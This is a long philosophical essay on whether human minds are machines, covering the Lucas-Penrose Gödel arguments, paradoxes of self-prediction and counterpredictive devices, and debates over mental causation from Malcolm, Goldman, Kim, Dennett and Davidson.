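Lucas anticipated some obvious replies. An engineer could add G to the machine's axioms, or add a rule that generates an endless series of Gödel sentences, but either change would produce a new machine with its own Gödel sentence. A random element, such as one driven by radium decay, would not help either if it chose only among steps that keep the machine consistent.

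Lucas granted that machines might outdo people in nearly every respect, and claimed only that each consistent machine has some true sentence that it cannot prove. The proofs that AI systems produced in 2026, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis reported in the Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, therefore do not settle the argument.

C. H. Whiteley replied to Lucas in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Lucas contradicts himself if he asserts it, but everyone else can see that it is true. Other people therefore have an advantage over Lucas on one sentence, which hardly shows that they are a different kind of thing from him.

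### Knowing that the machine is consistent

The weak point is the claim that the mathematician can see that G is true. Gödel's reasoning shows only that if F is consistent, then G is true. Paul Benacerraf pointed out in *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (1967) that the machine can prove this conditional too. To go beyond the machine, the mathematician must know that F is consistent.

It can be very hard to know whether a formal system is consistent. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, gave the example of a system that consists of the standard axioms of arithmetic plus the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about prime numbers. This system is consistent if and only if the hypothesis is true, and nobody knew whether it was when Koellner wrote. The proof in November 2026 settled that case, but Lucas's argument requires that people be able to settle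 every such case. No machine can do that, so assuming that people can do it assumes what Lucas set out to prove.

One objection to Lucas's argument is that people may not be consistent. Lucas replied that our contradictions are mistakes, which we give up when we notice them. A truly inconsistent machine would be ready to assert anything, because in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction. He also suggested that we must assume our own consistency to think at all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* points out that an inconsistency might be buried so deep that nobody ever draws absurd conclusions from it, and that having to assume we are consistent doesn't make us so.

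### A machine that cannot identify itself

Benacerraf granted that people can prove only truths and asked what would then follow. He found that, for any machine W, these three statements cannot all be true:

- The mathematician can prove that W's theorems include basic arithmetic.
- The mathematician can prove that everything W proves is something the mathematician can prove too.
- W can prove everything the mathematician can prove.

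Lucas wanted to reject the last of these statements for every machine. But a mathematician could be a machine, which would make the last statement true of some W, provided one of the others is false. For example, the program might be too complicated for the mathematician to work out. Someone who can observe only the machine's inputs and outputs could not write down its Gödel sentence, because constructing it requires the program.

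In *Satan stultified* (1968), Lucas replied that his argument was a way to refute any specific version of mechanism that someone puts forward, not a direct proof. The mechanist must first name a machine. Lucas later added that other mathematicians and computers could help to find the Gödel sentence if the machine was complicated. This is a good defence against an opponent who claims to know the program. But mechanism requires only that some set of laws governs what a person does, not that anyone can write the laws down, so a mechanist can decline to name a machine and still be right.

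Gödel himself drew a more careful conclusion in a 1951 lecture. He held that either no machine can match the human mind in mathematics, or there are mathematical problems that no human mind could ever solve, or both. He meant an idealised human mind, with unlimited time and no careless errors.

Suppose some machine proves exactly what the idealised mind can prove, and that all of it is true. The machine is then consistent, and by Gödel's second theorem it cannot prove the true statement that it is consistent. The mind can prove only the same theorems, so it cannot prove this statement either. It also cannot prove the negation, which is false, so no human proof can settle whether the machine is consistent.

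Gödel believed that no machine could match the mind, but he did not claim to have proved it. Koellner described later work that supports Gödel's caution. William Reinhardt stated the assumptions about proof and truth as formal axioms and showed that Gödel's either-or conclusion follows from them. He also showed that the axioms are compatible with the idealised mind being a machine. Timothy Carlson proved that they are even compatible with the mind knowing that it is a machine. The axioms do rule out the mind knowing which machine it is.

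Knowledge here means mathematical certainty, which brain research doesn't provide. Suppose neuroscientists worked out a mathematician's complete program and showed it to her. She might have excellent evidence that the program was hers and still lack a proof that everything it produces is true. Gödel said in conversation that the theorems imply we would either not know the machine's exact specification or not know that it works correctly.

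### Penrose's version

The physicist Roger Penrose defended an argument close to Lucas's in 1989, then published a new one in 1994 that does not require anyone to discover their own program. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out roughly as follows. Suppose that a system F captures all of a mathematician's reasoning. She knows that her reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths, so she knows that F is sound. The system F′, which is F plus the statement that she is F, must then be sound too, so she can see that its Gödel sentence is true. But under the same supposition, her reasoning is exactly what F′ can do, and F′ cannot prove its own Gödel sentence. This is a contradiction, so no system captures all of her reasoning.

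Critics have mostly attacked the claim that a mathematician knows her reasoning is sound. Drew McDermott pointed out that mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's faulty proof of the four-colour theorem from 1879 until 1890. Penrose replied that such errors can be corrected and that only "unassailable" truths count, but McDermott found the idea of unassailable truth too vague.

David Chalmers argued that knowing one's own soundness leads to a contradiction whether or not one is a machine. Benacerraf had already noticed a similar problem. If I know that whatever I can prove is true, I can derive a contradiction from the sentence "I cannot prove this sentence". If I could prove it, it would be true, so I could not prove it. Therefore I cannot prove it. But that is what the sentence says, so I have just proved it. This reasoning does not assume that I am a machine, so Penrose cannot safely blame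 that assumption for the contradiction in his own argument.

More recent work has looked for a version of Penrose's argument that avoids such paradoxes. In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (2018), Koellner found that the argument needs a concept of truth that also applies to sentences about truth. *Penrose New Argument and Paradox* reports that no consistent theory allows a straightforward formal version of the argument. The paper constructs a theory in which Penrose's general strategy works, but finds the resulting argument implausible because it depends on a pathological feature.

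Mechanism in Malcolm's sense, the view that laws govern bodily movements, could survive even if Lucas or Penrose were right, because their arguments are about whether a computer program can match human mathematics. Penrose proposed that consciousness depends on quantum processes in microtubules, tiny tubes of protein inside cells, and that a computer cannot simulate the physics involved. Tegmark's calculation of how briefly quantum states last in a brain counts against this proposal. But if Penrose were right, physical laws could still govern everything people do, although no computer could fully work out the consequences.

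A computer also doesn't have to prove what a mathematician can prove in order to predict what the mathematician will do. Suppose Lucas reads a Gödel sentence, follows the reasoning and writes "true" beside it. An accurate simulation of his brain and hand would show him writing "true", even if the computer had not derived the sentence from any axioms of arithmetic.

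## Predictions that reach the person predicted

If someone shows Lucas that the simulation of his brain predicts he will write "true" beside the Gödel sentence, he can write "false" instead. A very simple machine can also act against a forecast it receives, so this ability is not evidence that people are not machines.

Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a green lamp and a red lamp. When someone feeds in a prediction of which lamp the box will light, it lights the other one.

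| Prediction fed in | Lamp |
|---|---|
| green | red |
| red | green |

A counterpredictive device is a machine or person that receives a prediction of its own behaviour and does something else. The lamp device has a single internal state, so von Foerster would have called it a trivial machine. Its rule is deterministic, and anyone can read it in full. A bystander who sees which prediction the device receives can always tell which lamp will light, but the prediction it receives is always wrong.

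In a deterministic world, Laplace's intelligence should know which lamp on the box will light. But if it has to feed its prediction into the box, the lamp it didn't predict will light. Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability. The box is easy to build with a battery and a switch, so the problem must lie with the intelligence or with the task.

### Popper and MacKay

Karl Popper argued in 1950 that even in classical physics, which has no quantum chance, no predictor inside the world could foresee everything. He focused on predictors that try to foresee their own future. Takács explains one of Popper's reasons in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*. Once a system gains information about its predictor, the system's behaviour depends on what the predictor does. The predictor then has to predict itself, and Popper thought it could never hold enough information about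 its own state to do so.

Popper also used Gödel's theorems to suggest that a computer could not foresee whether it would later be able to settle a question about the consistency of its own information. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, replied that an engineer could build a predictor that answers every such question with an error message, a response that would be easy to foresee.

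In 1960, the British brain researcher Donald MacKay made a related argument about people. He held that even if a brain worked like clockwork, its owner would not be obliged to believe a forecast of their own choice, because believing it would change the brain that the forecast described. In Takács's version, the laws of nature and the state of Peter's brain imply that he will do P. When he reads "P" on a screen, his brain changes, so the forecast rests on an outdated description. A new forecast would change his brain again when he read it.

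A forecast based on someone's brain state can still be correct after reading it has changed that state. Someone who reads that he will eat lunch today is in a slightly different state afterwards, but he still eats lunch. Takács concludes that Peter could never predict his own decisions with certainty because he can always contradict the forecast, but this ability makes the forecast unreliable only if he is inclined to use it.

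MacKay went further, proposing that a prediction is true only if it would hold whether or not the person learned of and believed it. By that standard, no statement about a future human action is true or false. Rummens and Cuypers found the standard implausible, because what people do often depends on what they have been told. If a forecast in a sealed envelope matches what the person later does, we would ordinarily call it true.

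### Scriven's proof

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, looked for a choice that nobody could predict even in secret, since "secret predictions are still predictions."

People can sometimes infer a forecast that nobody has told them. If an insurance agent refuses to cover a driver with a bad record, the driver can infer that the agent expects another accident, and may then drive carefully enough to avoid one. Scriven imagined a chooser who works out the forecast from the predictor's own data. His proof has three conditions:

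1. The chooser must take one of two or more options, and is able to take any of them.
2. The chooser wants above all to falsify the prediction. More exactly, surprising the predictor is worth more than the difference between the best option and the worst.
3. The chooser knows what data the predictor has, and can work out everything they imply about the choice before making it.

For example, suppose one dish on a menu is worth 10 to the chooser, another is worth 7, and surprising the predictor adds 5. If the predictor expects the better dish, the chooser gets 12 from ordering the worse one and 10 from ordering the better one.

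Suppose the predictor's data correctly implied that the chooser would take a particular option. The chooser would work this out in time and take a different one, so the prediction would be false, which contradicts the supposition. The data therefore imply either a false prediction or none, and if all the data are true, they imply none.

Scriven designed his proof to work without randomness. If the chooser instead rolled a fair die with one face for each of n options, the predictor would have a 1 in n chance of guessing correctly. Scriven also thought the choice had a cause. An observer could explain it afterwards, which was all he took determinism to require. He concluded that determinism does not imply predictability in principle, at least for a predictor whose data and reasoning the chooser can copy.

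A chooser with n options can defeat at most n − 1 predictors who each name a different option, because n such predictors would cover every option. If the box has only two lamps and always defies the first forecaster, a second forecaster who always disagrees with the first will always be right.

### Whether both sides can finish

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), the philosopher David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson found a hidden assumption in the proof. The predictor's failure shows that a choice is unpredictable in principle only if the predictor is as good as any could be, with enough computing power to finish the calculation, and the chooser has enough to finish copying it. They pointed out that these requirements may conflict, because how much calculation each side needs depends on how much the other does.

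Suppose, for simplicity, that each side has to do at least one more step than the other to finish. A predictor who can do 1,000 steps will defeat a chooser who can do 900 but lose to one who can do 1,100. Either side can be beaten by an opponent who can do enough steps. But no pair exists in which each can finish against the other, because each would have to do more steps than the other. Scriven's proof needs such a pair. Lewis and Richardson saw no reason to think one is possible, and they treated the proof as a good reason to think it is not.

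Scriven could instead have given the chooser unlimited time. But then the predictor could have unlimited time as well, and both would calculate for ever unless some predictor and chooser could both finish their calculations when matched against each other. Lewis and Richardson denied that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

Their reply refutes the claim that there is a choice no possible predictor could predict, but not the weaker claim that every predictor has some chooser it cannot predict. The weaker claim resembles Lloyd's result that a general predictor must sometimes be slower than the decider. Rummens and Cuypers answered that computing speed becomes irrelevant if the predictor must hand over its prediction at a fixed time, early enough for the chooser to react. They are right, which is why the box with two lamps needs almost no computing power. But their argument assumes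 that the prediction is disclosed, and Scriven had wanted to show that secret predictions fail too.

Rummens and Cuypers also found a gap in Scriven's logic. He argued that the predictor cannot work out the choice and concluded that the data do not imply it. In a deterministic world, complete data about the predictor, the chooser and their surroundings do imply the choice, even if neither the predictor nor the chooser can derive it in time.

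### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

Some disclosed forecasts come true because the forecaster has allowed for their effect. Suppose that announcing a probability p changes the true probability to f(p). The announcement is correct only if

p = f(p)

Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point of f. In 1954 the American social scientist Herbert Simon, and separately the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, used a theorem about fixed points to argue that correct public predictions of social behaviour are possible. If f is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps, and p can take any value from 0 to 1, a fixed point must exist. To see why, let g(p) = f(p) − p. Because f(p) is a probability between 0 and 1, g is at least 0 when p = 0 and at most 0 when p = 1. Since g is also continuous, it must equal 0 for some p in that range, and that p is a fixed point.

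The same equation applies to shares of a vote. Suppose a candidate would win 60% if nobody published a forecast. Each point above 50% in a published forecast lowers her share by half a point, because some supporters decide that she does not need them. If a pollster announces 60%, she will get 55%. The correct announcement is about 56.7%, because it lowers her share by about 3.3 points, from 60% to 56.7%.

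Scriven thought that a determined chooser could falsify announced probabilities as easily as definite predictions. If the predictor announces that the chooser will pick from a given set of options r% of the time, the chooser can pick from it (100 − r)% of the time. But with this strategy, an announcement of 50% would be correct. That announcement would be of little use for guessing a single choice between two options, since it gives both the same odds.

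A chooser can make every announced probability wrong only if the response, f(p), jumps from one value to another. For example, the chooser might always take the first option when the announced probability of taking it is below 50%, and never take it otherwise. Then f(p) is 1 when p is below 50% and 0 when p is 50% or above, so it never equals p.

Scriven argued that elections can contain a jump too, because the predicted winner changes at 50%. Suppose 52% of voters support a candidate, but 5% of the electorate will desert her if a forecast shows her winning. If the pollster announces any figure above 50%, she will get 47%. If the pollster announces 50% or less, nobody will desert and she will get 52%. No announcement is correct in this case, but if only 1% would desert, an announcement of 51% would be correct.

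A forecaster needs to know how people would have voted without a forecast and how they will respond to one. Scriven noted that Simon's method depends on voters not knowing these things. A single rich voter who paid for the same research could try to upset the result.

The theorem doesn't help anyone predict the box with two lamps, because the box accepts only "red" or "green", the two ends of the scale, and responds to each with the other.

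Some responses have several fixed points, meaning that more than one forecast would come true if announced. If announcing that a bank will fail makes its customers withdraw their money, and announcing that it is safe keeps them calm, either announcement may be correct. The forecaster must then choose between them on other grounds, such as which outcome would be better. Rummens and Cuypers gave the extreme case of a fatalist who does whatever is forecast, so every forecast comes true.

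Ismael compared deciding to making a self-fulfilling forecast. A person who decides to go for a walk makes it likely that they will go, so they can choose which forecast to make by considering its consequences instead of looking for evidence about what they will do. This plausibly explains why deciding differs from predicting, and it applies equally in a deterministic world.

### The book of life

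In 1968 the philosopher Alvin Goldman considered a book that correctly describes a person's whole life, including what happens after the person reads it. He suggested that in some deterministic worlds such a book could exist and the person could read it without making it false.

Every entry that the reader sees in advance has to be a fixed point, something the reader will still do after reading it. An entry about spending Tuesday in bed could come true because the reader has flu, but an entry about insulting a friend might make the reader avoid doing so. The author would have to find a life that the reader would still live after reading about it, and for some readers there may be none. No complete book could exist for a reader who was as contrary as the box and saw the entries in time to defy them.

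Rummens and Cuypers accepted that a world could contain a correct book of life, but thought it would be a philosophically unimportant quirk, because determinism does not guarantee that a reader's responses will match the entries. They are right that there is no guarantee, but the possibility of such a book still refutes the claim that people can never read a true account of their own future.

### Predictors inside and outside the world

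Rummens and Cuypers explained the paradox by distinguishing an outside observer from an embedded predictor, which is itself part of the world it predicts and can affect it. Let U₀ be the state of the world at some early time, P the prediction that the embedded predictor prints, and A the action it is trying to predict. In a deterministic world, the early state fixes both:

P = g(U₀)
A = h(U₀)

To be correct, the embedded predictor also needs P = A. But the first two equations already fix P and A, which may not be equal. For the box they never are, because A is always the opposite of P. An outside observer's prediction is not among the events these equations describe, so the observer can work out A from the early state and predict it, whatever the embedded predictor prints.

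Suppose an engineer programs the embedded predictor to print "green" whenever it can't find a correct answer. Anyone who knows this can infer that the box will light red, and Rummens and Cuypers noted that the predictor can too. It still can't correctly print "red", because the box would then light green. The paradox therefore limits what the predictor can correctly tell the box rather than what it can infer.

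Whether a prediction affects the outcome matters more than where the predictor is. An outsider who had to send predictions into the world would also fail with the box. Astronomers are inside the world but can predict Jupiter's position because their calculations have almost no effect on its orbit. Rummens and Cuypers pointed out that the effect is never exactly zero, because gravity and electromagnetism have unlimited range. Popper had said that complete isolation would need a "one-way membrane" between the predictor and what it predicts. In most cases partial isolation is enough. If announcing p hardly changes the outcome, the fixed point is very close to what would have happened without the announcement.

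### The missing total state

Ismael argued that an embedded predictor could never be Laplace's intelligence, because no part of the world can have all the information that determinism requires. In Newton's physics, no list of earlier events implies a later one by itself, because something missing from the list might exert a force that changes the outcome. The predictor therefore also needs to know that the list is complete. Observing more particular things never establishes this, just as more presses never prove that a box has no further hidden states.

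Relativity also limits prediction, because nothing travels faster than light. Suppose the predictor gives its prediction at noon, and the lamp lights at 12:01. A burst of radiation that left a source 18 million kilometres away half a minute before noon will arrive half a minute after noon. It can affect the lamp, but no trace of it could have reached the predictor by noon. However early the prediction is made, some events that could influence the outcome are too far away for the predictor to know about in time.

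In relativity, observers moving at different speeds can disagree about whether such a distant event happens before or after noon. Ismael also argued that the event is therefore no more settled at noon than the lamp is, and that information about the total state of the world is partly information from the future.

This is a good reason to doubt that anything inside the world could predict everything in it. But distant radiation doesn't explain why predictions fail with the box, since a forecaster who knew about every ray and particle would fail in the same way. Ismael also recognised this, and explained that even a predictor with no missing information will fail if every route from the past to the lamp passes through its own prediction.

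### Dorst's lucky guess

Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, objected that the predictor could guess the total state without knowing it. In Dorst's example, a scientist called Avi guesses the laws of nature and the state of the world at some past moment. Her envious colleague Trey plans to calculate what her guess implies about a counterpredictive device, then feed the result into the device. If Trey calculates correctly and the device works, Avi's guess must be wrong, however she revises it. Dorst noted that Avi would therefore have reason to win Trey over, and found it very strange that a future event should guarantee an error about the past.

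Dorst's solution depends on what laws of nature are. If laws govern events, as many philosophers think, they are already in force when Avi guesses. On the rival view, named after David Hume, laws are only the best summary of everything that ever happens. If the future does not exist yet, there is no complete history to summarise, so the laws are not yet settled. Avi's guess and the device's response will be part of the history that settles them. Dorst compared her to someone who must name a piano tune by playing a note on the same piano, which changes the tune.

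Dorst acknowledged that this explanation works only if future events do not yet exist, a view that seems to conflict with relativity. Dorst also accepted that the impossibility may need no explanation, and argued only that it is better to have one.

A simpler explanation may be available. In a deterministic world, the early state fixes Avi's guess along with everything else. No early state that leads to Trey calculating correctly and the device working can also lead to a correct guess, because the lamp would then have to be both red and green. So if Trey is going to succeed, the early state already ensures that Avi will guess wrongly, and nothing in the future needs to affect her guess. Dorst might reply that this only restates the impossibility, but it does so without requiring any particular view of laws or time.

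### An impossible instruction

Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, argued that the paradox shows nothing about determinism. In his main example, a row of five dominoes is about to fall, and a heavy block can go in either of two slots. In the nearer slot the block props up the last domino, and in the farther slot it lets the domino fall. A demon outside this small world has to predict what the last domino will do. The demon signals "it will fall" by putting the block in the nearer slot and "it will stand" by putting it in the farther slot.

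Without the words about prediction, the demon's instruction is to bring about one of two situations. Either the block is in the nearer slot and the domino falls, or it is in the farther slot and the domino stands. The physics of the dominoes rules out both, so the demon fails even though it knows exactly how the dominoes work.

The meaning of each slot is only a convention. If we swapped the two meanings, the same dominoes and block would make every prediction come true. Syrakos concluded that the paradox reveals no hidden freedom in deterministic systems. He hopes that people have non-physical free will, but he found no support for that in the paradox either.

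Syrakos did see one difference between people and dominoes. A person who defies a forecast responds to its meaning, and would defy it in any language they understood. He took this as a sign that reasons, rather than physical causes, ultimately drive what people do. But an engineer could connect the box to a translation program, and the box would then defy forecasts in dozens of languages.

Syrakos is right about determinism, since the dominoes and the box obey their rules throughout. But the paradox shows, contrary to a common assumption, that someone who knows enough to predict a system cannot always tell the system what it will do and still be right.

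### Questions about one's own answer

An embedded predictor faces a limit even if it never discloses a prediction. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) proves this for any physical device that answers yes-or-no questions, whether it observes, remembers, predicts or controls.

He described a device by two functions of the history of the universe, u. X(u) gives the device's setup, including the question it is considering, and Y(u) gives its answer. The device can infer a quantity if, for every value the quantity might have, there is a setup that guarantees a correct answer to the question "Does the quantity have this value?" The guarantee has to hold in every possible history in which the device has that setup. This definition also counts answers that are right by accident.

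Wolpert's first theorem is that every device has some quantity it cannot infer. The proof takes the device's own answer as the quantity. To infer it, the device would need a setup that guarantees a correct answer to the question "Is your answer to this question no?" No such setup exists, because the correct answer is yes exactly when the device answers no.

The second theorem shows that two devices cannot both be able to infer each other's answers if they can be set up independently. Suppose someone asks one device, Bob, whether the other, Alice, is answering yes, and asks Alice whether Bob is answering no. Bob is right only if their answers are the same, and Alice is right only if they are different, so they cannot both be right.

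These theorems assume almost nothing about physics. They hold even in a finite universe with no chaos or quantum effects, and even for devices with unlimited computing power. They also apply to answers given after the event. A second device may be able to infer what the first cannot, but a team of devices with a supervisor counts as one larger device, so there is also something it cannot infer.

The limit means that every predictor in the world has at least one question it cannot reliably answer, and the question in the proof is about the predictor's own answer. It does not stop a machine from correctly predicting what a person in the next room will do.

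Syrakos argued for a much broader limit, that no computer can predict its own future. He reasoned that if a computer could work out its own state twice as far ahead as it had been running, the predicted state would contain a prediction of a still later state, and so on without end. A finite memory could not hold all these predictions. This argument is too strong, because a finite machine with no input eventually repeats itself, so its whole future contains only a finite amount of information. A program that counts seconds can also easily work out what it will display in an hour. But a computer does seem unable to predict its future in time by simulating each of its steps, because it would also have to simulate the simulation.

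### Sealed forecasts

In Krumm and Müller's story, the evening before a cook chooses his breakfast, scientists lock a simulation of him in a safe. The paradox does not imply that the simulation's result will be wrong if they keep it secret until he has chosen.

The philosopher Victor Gijsbers has argued that keeping the prediction secret, or even making it from outside the universe, may not be enough to avoid the paradox. In Takács's account of the argument, the paradox has the same structure as Turing's proof about the halting problem. If the cook can run the scientists' procedure on himself and then make a different breakfast from the one it predicts, the procedure will fail wherever anyone runs it. Takács takes this kind of unpredictability to refute scientific determinism, but he defines that doctrine to include complete predictability, so the argument does not refute determinism without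 that requirement.

Gijsbers's argument defeats that procedure, but the cook must choose by breakfast, which limits how much he can calculate. Since his world is deterministic, scientists with accurate data can instead simulate everything he does until then, including his attempt to run the first procedure. This simulation will give the right answer, and he cannot run it on himself in time because it takes at least as many steps as he has. A fast enough computer could finish it before he chooses. No single procedure works against every chooser who can run it, but for each chooser with a deadline, some outside predictor with greater computing power can predict the choice.

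The arguments therefore rule out two kinds of predictor. The first must give a definite prediction to a chooser who will always contradict it and has time to do so. The second is part of the world and reliably answers every question about it, including questions about its own answers. They don't rule out a secret forecast by someone whose calculations do not affect the choice, and such a forecast is enough for the argument for mechanism. Soon and colleagues' brain-scan predictions were of this kind, because the team tested them on button presses that participants had already made.

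A secret forecast is hard to use without revealing it. The insurance agent never told the driver what he expected, but his refusal made it obvious. Scriven concluded that anyone with secret, reliable information about an opponent should save it until a great deal is at stake, because once they act on it, the opponent may work out what they know.

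## Predicting movements and explaining actions

Suppose scientists can predict every movement of a town councillor called Maria from the state of her brain and what reaches her senses, and they keep their predictions secret. At a council meeting, the chair asks who is in favour of building a library. Maria's right arm goes up. The scientists predicted this movement, but Maria was also voting for the library, and she would say she did so because she wanted the town to have one. She could have made the same movement to stretch or to wave to a friend, and in another council she could have cast the same vote by pressing a button. If the scientists can account for the movement without mentioning the library, it is not obvious what her reason still explains.

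### Malcolm's argument

Malcolm argued that her reason would explain nothing. Everyday explanations rely roughly on the principle that if Maria wants a library and believes she must raise her arm to get it, she will raise it unless something interferes, such as an injury or fear of her neighbours. Malcolm held that this principle is true because of what "want" means. If nothing interfered and her arm stayed down, she did not really want one. Experiments could, by contrast, show that a neural law is false. He concluded that brain research could never refute the everyday principle, but might show that it applies to nobody.

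Malcolm's own example was a man climbing a ladder to fetch his hat. Applied to Maria, the argument runs as follows:

1. The state of Maria's nervous system was sufficient for her arm to go up.
2. Her arm would therefore have gone up in the same way even if she had not wanted a library.
3. A wish causes a movement only if the movement would not have happened without it.
4. Her wish therefore did not cause her arm to go up.

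The same reasoning applies to every movement anyone makes. Malcolm thought it made no sense to say that people have wishes and intentions that never affect what they do, so a mechanist has to conclude that nobody has any.

Malcolm compared this with a man who turns a doorknob just as a hidden electric motor opens the door. The man did not open the door, because his action made no difference to it. If a second motor turned the knob, he did not turn the knob either. He can still claim to have moved his hand, but Malcolm thought that a complete neural explanation of the hand's movement would rule out even that claim, and by the same reasoning Maria did not vote.

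Malcolm then argued that nobody can consistently assert mechanism. To assert something, a person must utter a sentence intentionally, so if mechanism rules out intentions, anyone who asserts it provides a counterexample. I can't truly assert that I am unconscious, though somebody else can, whereas nobody could truly assert mechanism. A mechanist also couldn't hold the view for a reason, since acting or speaking for a reason involves intention. Malcolm accepted that none of this makes mechanism false. There could be a world whose inhabitants were all mechanisms, but none of them would assert anything.

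This second argument depends entirely on the first. If a neural explanation is compatible with intentions, a mechanist can assert mechanism as easily as anything else. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Norman Malcolm (1911–1990)* reports that philosophers have found no obvious paradox in asserting that a machine's states can be thoughts and intentions. A teaching page from Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi, *Malcolm's Argument*, extends the first argument to machines, concluding that no machine could act autonomously because every machine's behaviour has an explanation like the neural one. That conclusion also depends on the claim that the two kinds of explanation compete. In a postscript, Malcolm admitted that he had not proved this claim, and hoped that his paper would provoke a convincing defence of the opposite view.

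### Goldman's reply

In his 1969 reply, Alvin Goldman agreed that a cause must be necessary for its effect, except when two separate causes are each sufficient. But he denied that Maria's wish becomes unnecessary once we find a sufficient neural state.

When the two-lamp box is in state 2, pressing A always lights the red lamp. If the previous press had been A, however, the box would have been in state 1, so the red lamp might not have lit. Similarly, if Maria had not wanted a library, her brain would presumably have been in a different state and her arm would have stayed down. Malcolm's mistake was to hold her neural state fixed while imagining that she lacked the wish, which the scientists' theory does not justify.

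Goldman's reply requires a reliable link between the wish and the neural state. Malcolm had considered two likely links and rejected both. The first is that the wish is the neural state. He objected that it is meaningless to look for an intention at some place in the brain. But scientists often give a precise meaning to a question that had none, and brain research might do so here. The second is that the neural state causes both the wish and the movement, while the wish causes nothing. He objected that the state that raises people's arms might then always come with an intention to keep them down, which he thought absurd.

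The second link also shows that Goldman's condition is not enough to make the wish a cause. A reliable barometer's fall meets the same condition, since no storm would have come if the barometer had not fallen, but the fall does not cause the storm. To show that Maria's wish is a cause and not only a sign, one has to explain how the wish is related to the state of her brain.

### The exclusion argument

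The philosopher Jaegwon Kim put this relation at the centre of the dispute in an essay published in Spanish as *Mecanismo, propósito y exclusión explicativa* (1990) and in his collected essays as *Mechanism, purpose, and explanatory exclusion* (1993). He argued that no event can have more than one complete and independent explanation. Maria's wish and her neural state can both explain why her arm went up, but the two explanations can't both be complete and independent of each other. Kim thought the wish could have its effect only by depending on the neural state.

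The principle is easiest to accept for causes. If two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, his death has two sufficient causes. This happens occasionally, but it would be an extraordinary coincidence if every human action had two such causes, one mental and one neural. So if the neural cause is sufficient and the wish is distinct from it, the wish seems to have no role in causing the action.

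According to *Explanatory exclusion and mental explanation* (2016), Kim at first allowed a separate mental cause as long as it depended on the physical one. He later excluded such causes too, because the physical cause is sufficient by itself. On the later view, Maria's wish can affect her arm only if it is identical with something physical.

A popular reply is that the neural state explains why her arm went up, while her wish explains why she voted for the library. *Agents, Mechanisms, and Other Minds* uses this reply against Malcolm, arguing that intentions explain actions rather than movements, so they never compete with neural states as explanations. A muscle cannot understand a proposal to build a library, so the content of an intention is the wrong sort of thing to make it contract.

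The reply is right that we usually want different things from the two explanations. If someone asks Maria why she raised her arm and she describes her motor neurons, she has not answered the question. But she voted by raising her arm. If her wish had no influence on whether the arm went up, it is hard to see how it could have influenced whether she voted. Campbell and Moore (2009), in *On Kim's exclusion principle*, concluded that no standard version of this reply entirely succeeds. They also argued that Kim can keep his principle only if he gives up his criticism of physicalists who deny that mental properties reduce to physical ones.

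*Mechanism and purpose* rejects the principle outright. It argues that explanations from goals and from mechanisms can each be complete, and that we lose something if we replace either with the other. The loss is real, but it does not show that the explanations are independent in Kim's sense, because two explanations can each contain information that the other lacks and still concern a single cause.

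### Dennett's three stances

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett started from how people make predictions. In a 1971 essay, he distinguished three strategies, which he called stances, and illustrated them with a chess computer.

- From the physical stance, we predict what something will do from its physical condition and the laws of nature.
- From the design stance, we assume that it will work as designed. We can predict that an alarm clock will ring at seven without knowing whether it contains a spring or a battery.
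- From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, then predict that it will do what best serves its aims. This is how most people predict a chess computer's next move.

The scientists predict how Maria's arm will move from something close to the physical stance. A colleague who knows she has spent years campaigning for a library can predict her vote in a few seconds, without knowing anything about her neurons. This method is less reliable, because Maria might misunderstand the motion or change her mind, but it takes far less work.

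Dennett did not think the strategies compete. In a 1973 essay on mechanism and responsibility, he pointed out that someone who gives a physical explanation does not assume that the agent is rational, which is different from assuming that she isn't. Malcolm's technician can leave out Maria's reasons without denying that she has any.

He also thought that a predictor confined to physics would miss something real. He imagined Martians who, like Laplace's intelligence, can foresee everything people do from the positions of their particles. When a stockbroker telephones an order for shares, the Martians foresee every movement of his fingers and every vibration of his vocal cords. But unless they think of him as wanting to buy shares, they do not see that countless other movements would have had the same effect on the market. They would foresee the movement of Maria's arm without noticing that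 any agreed signal for "yes" would have helped get the library built.

In a later essay (1991), Dennett explained what makes such a pattern real. A pattern exists in some data if the data can be described more briefly than by listing every item. For example, if nine councillors vote as they wish, nine facts about their wishes are enough to predict the vote, while a list of the particles in the room would be far longer.

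A Martian with unlimited computing power could also calculate what would have happened if Maria had nodded or pressed a button. It would find that a huge variety of movements lead to a library. So someone who starts from physics can find the pattern if they look for it. Dennett could answer that no shared physical feature distinguishes raised arms, nods and button presses from other movements, so a Martian who groups them together is already treating the councillors as voters. This seems right, but it means that the Martians miss the pattern because of what they choose to calculate, and nothing in physics prevents them from calculating it.

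Dennett counted anything as a believer if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably and in enough varied situations. A more serious difficulty for this view comes from a machine Ned Block imagined in 1981, which stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length and looks up each reply. We could predict its replies by treating it as intelligent, but it only searches a list. If that is not thinking, then whether something has beliefs depends partly on how it works inside, and not only on whether we can predict its behaviour.

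### Davidson's anomalous monism

Donald Davidson, another American philosopher, agreed with Kim that a mental cause must also be physical, but denied that strict laws connect the two. He called this view, which he published in 1970, anomalous monism. It is monism because every mental event that causes or is caused by anything is a physical event, and anomalous because mental events, described as mental, do not fall under strict laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* sets out its three principles:

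1. Some mental events cause physical events or are caused by them. Maria's decision causes her arm to go up.
2. Whenever one event causes another, a strict law covers the two.
3. No strict law can predict or explain mental events, or use them to predict or explain anything else.

A strict law accounts for everything that could prevent the outcome. It may give only a probability, as long as nothing further could improve the prediction.

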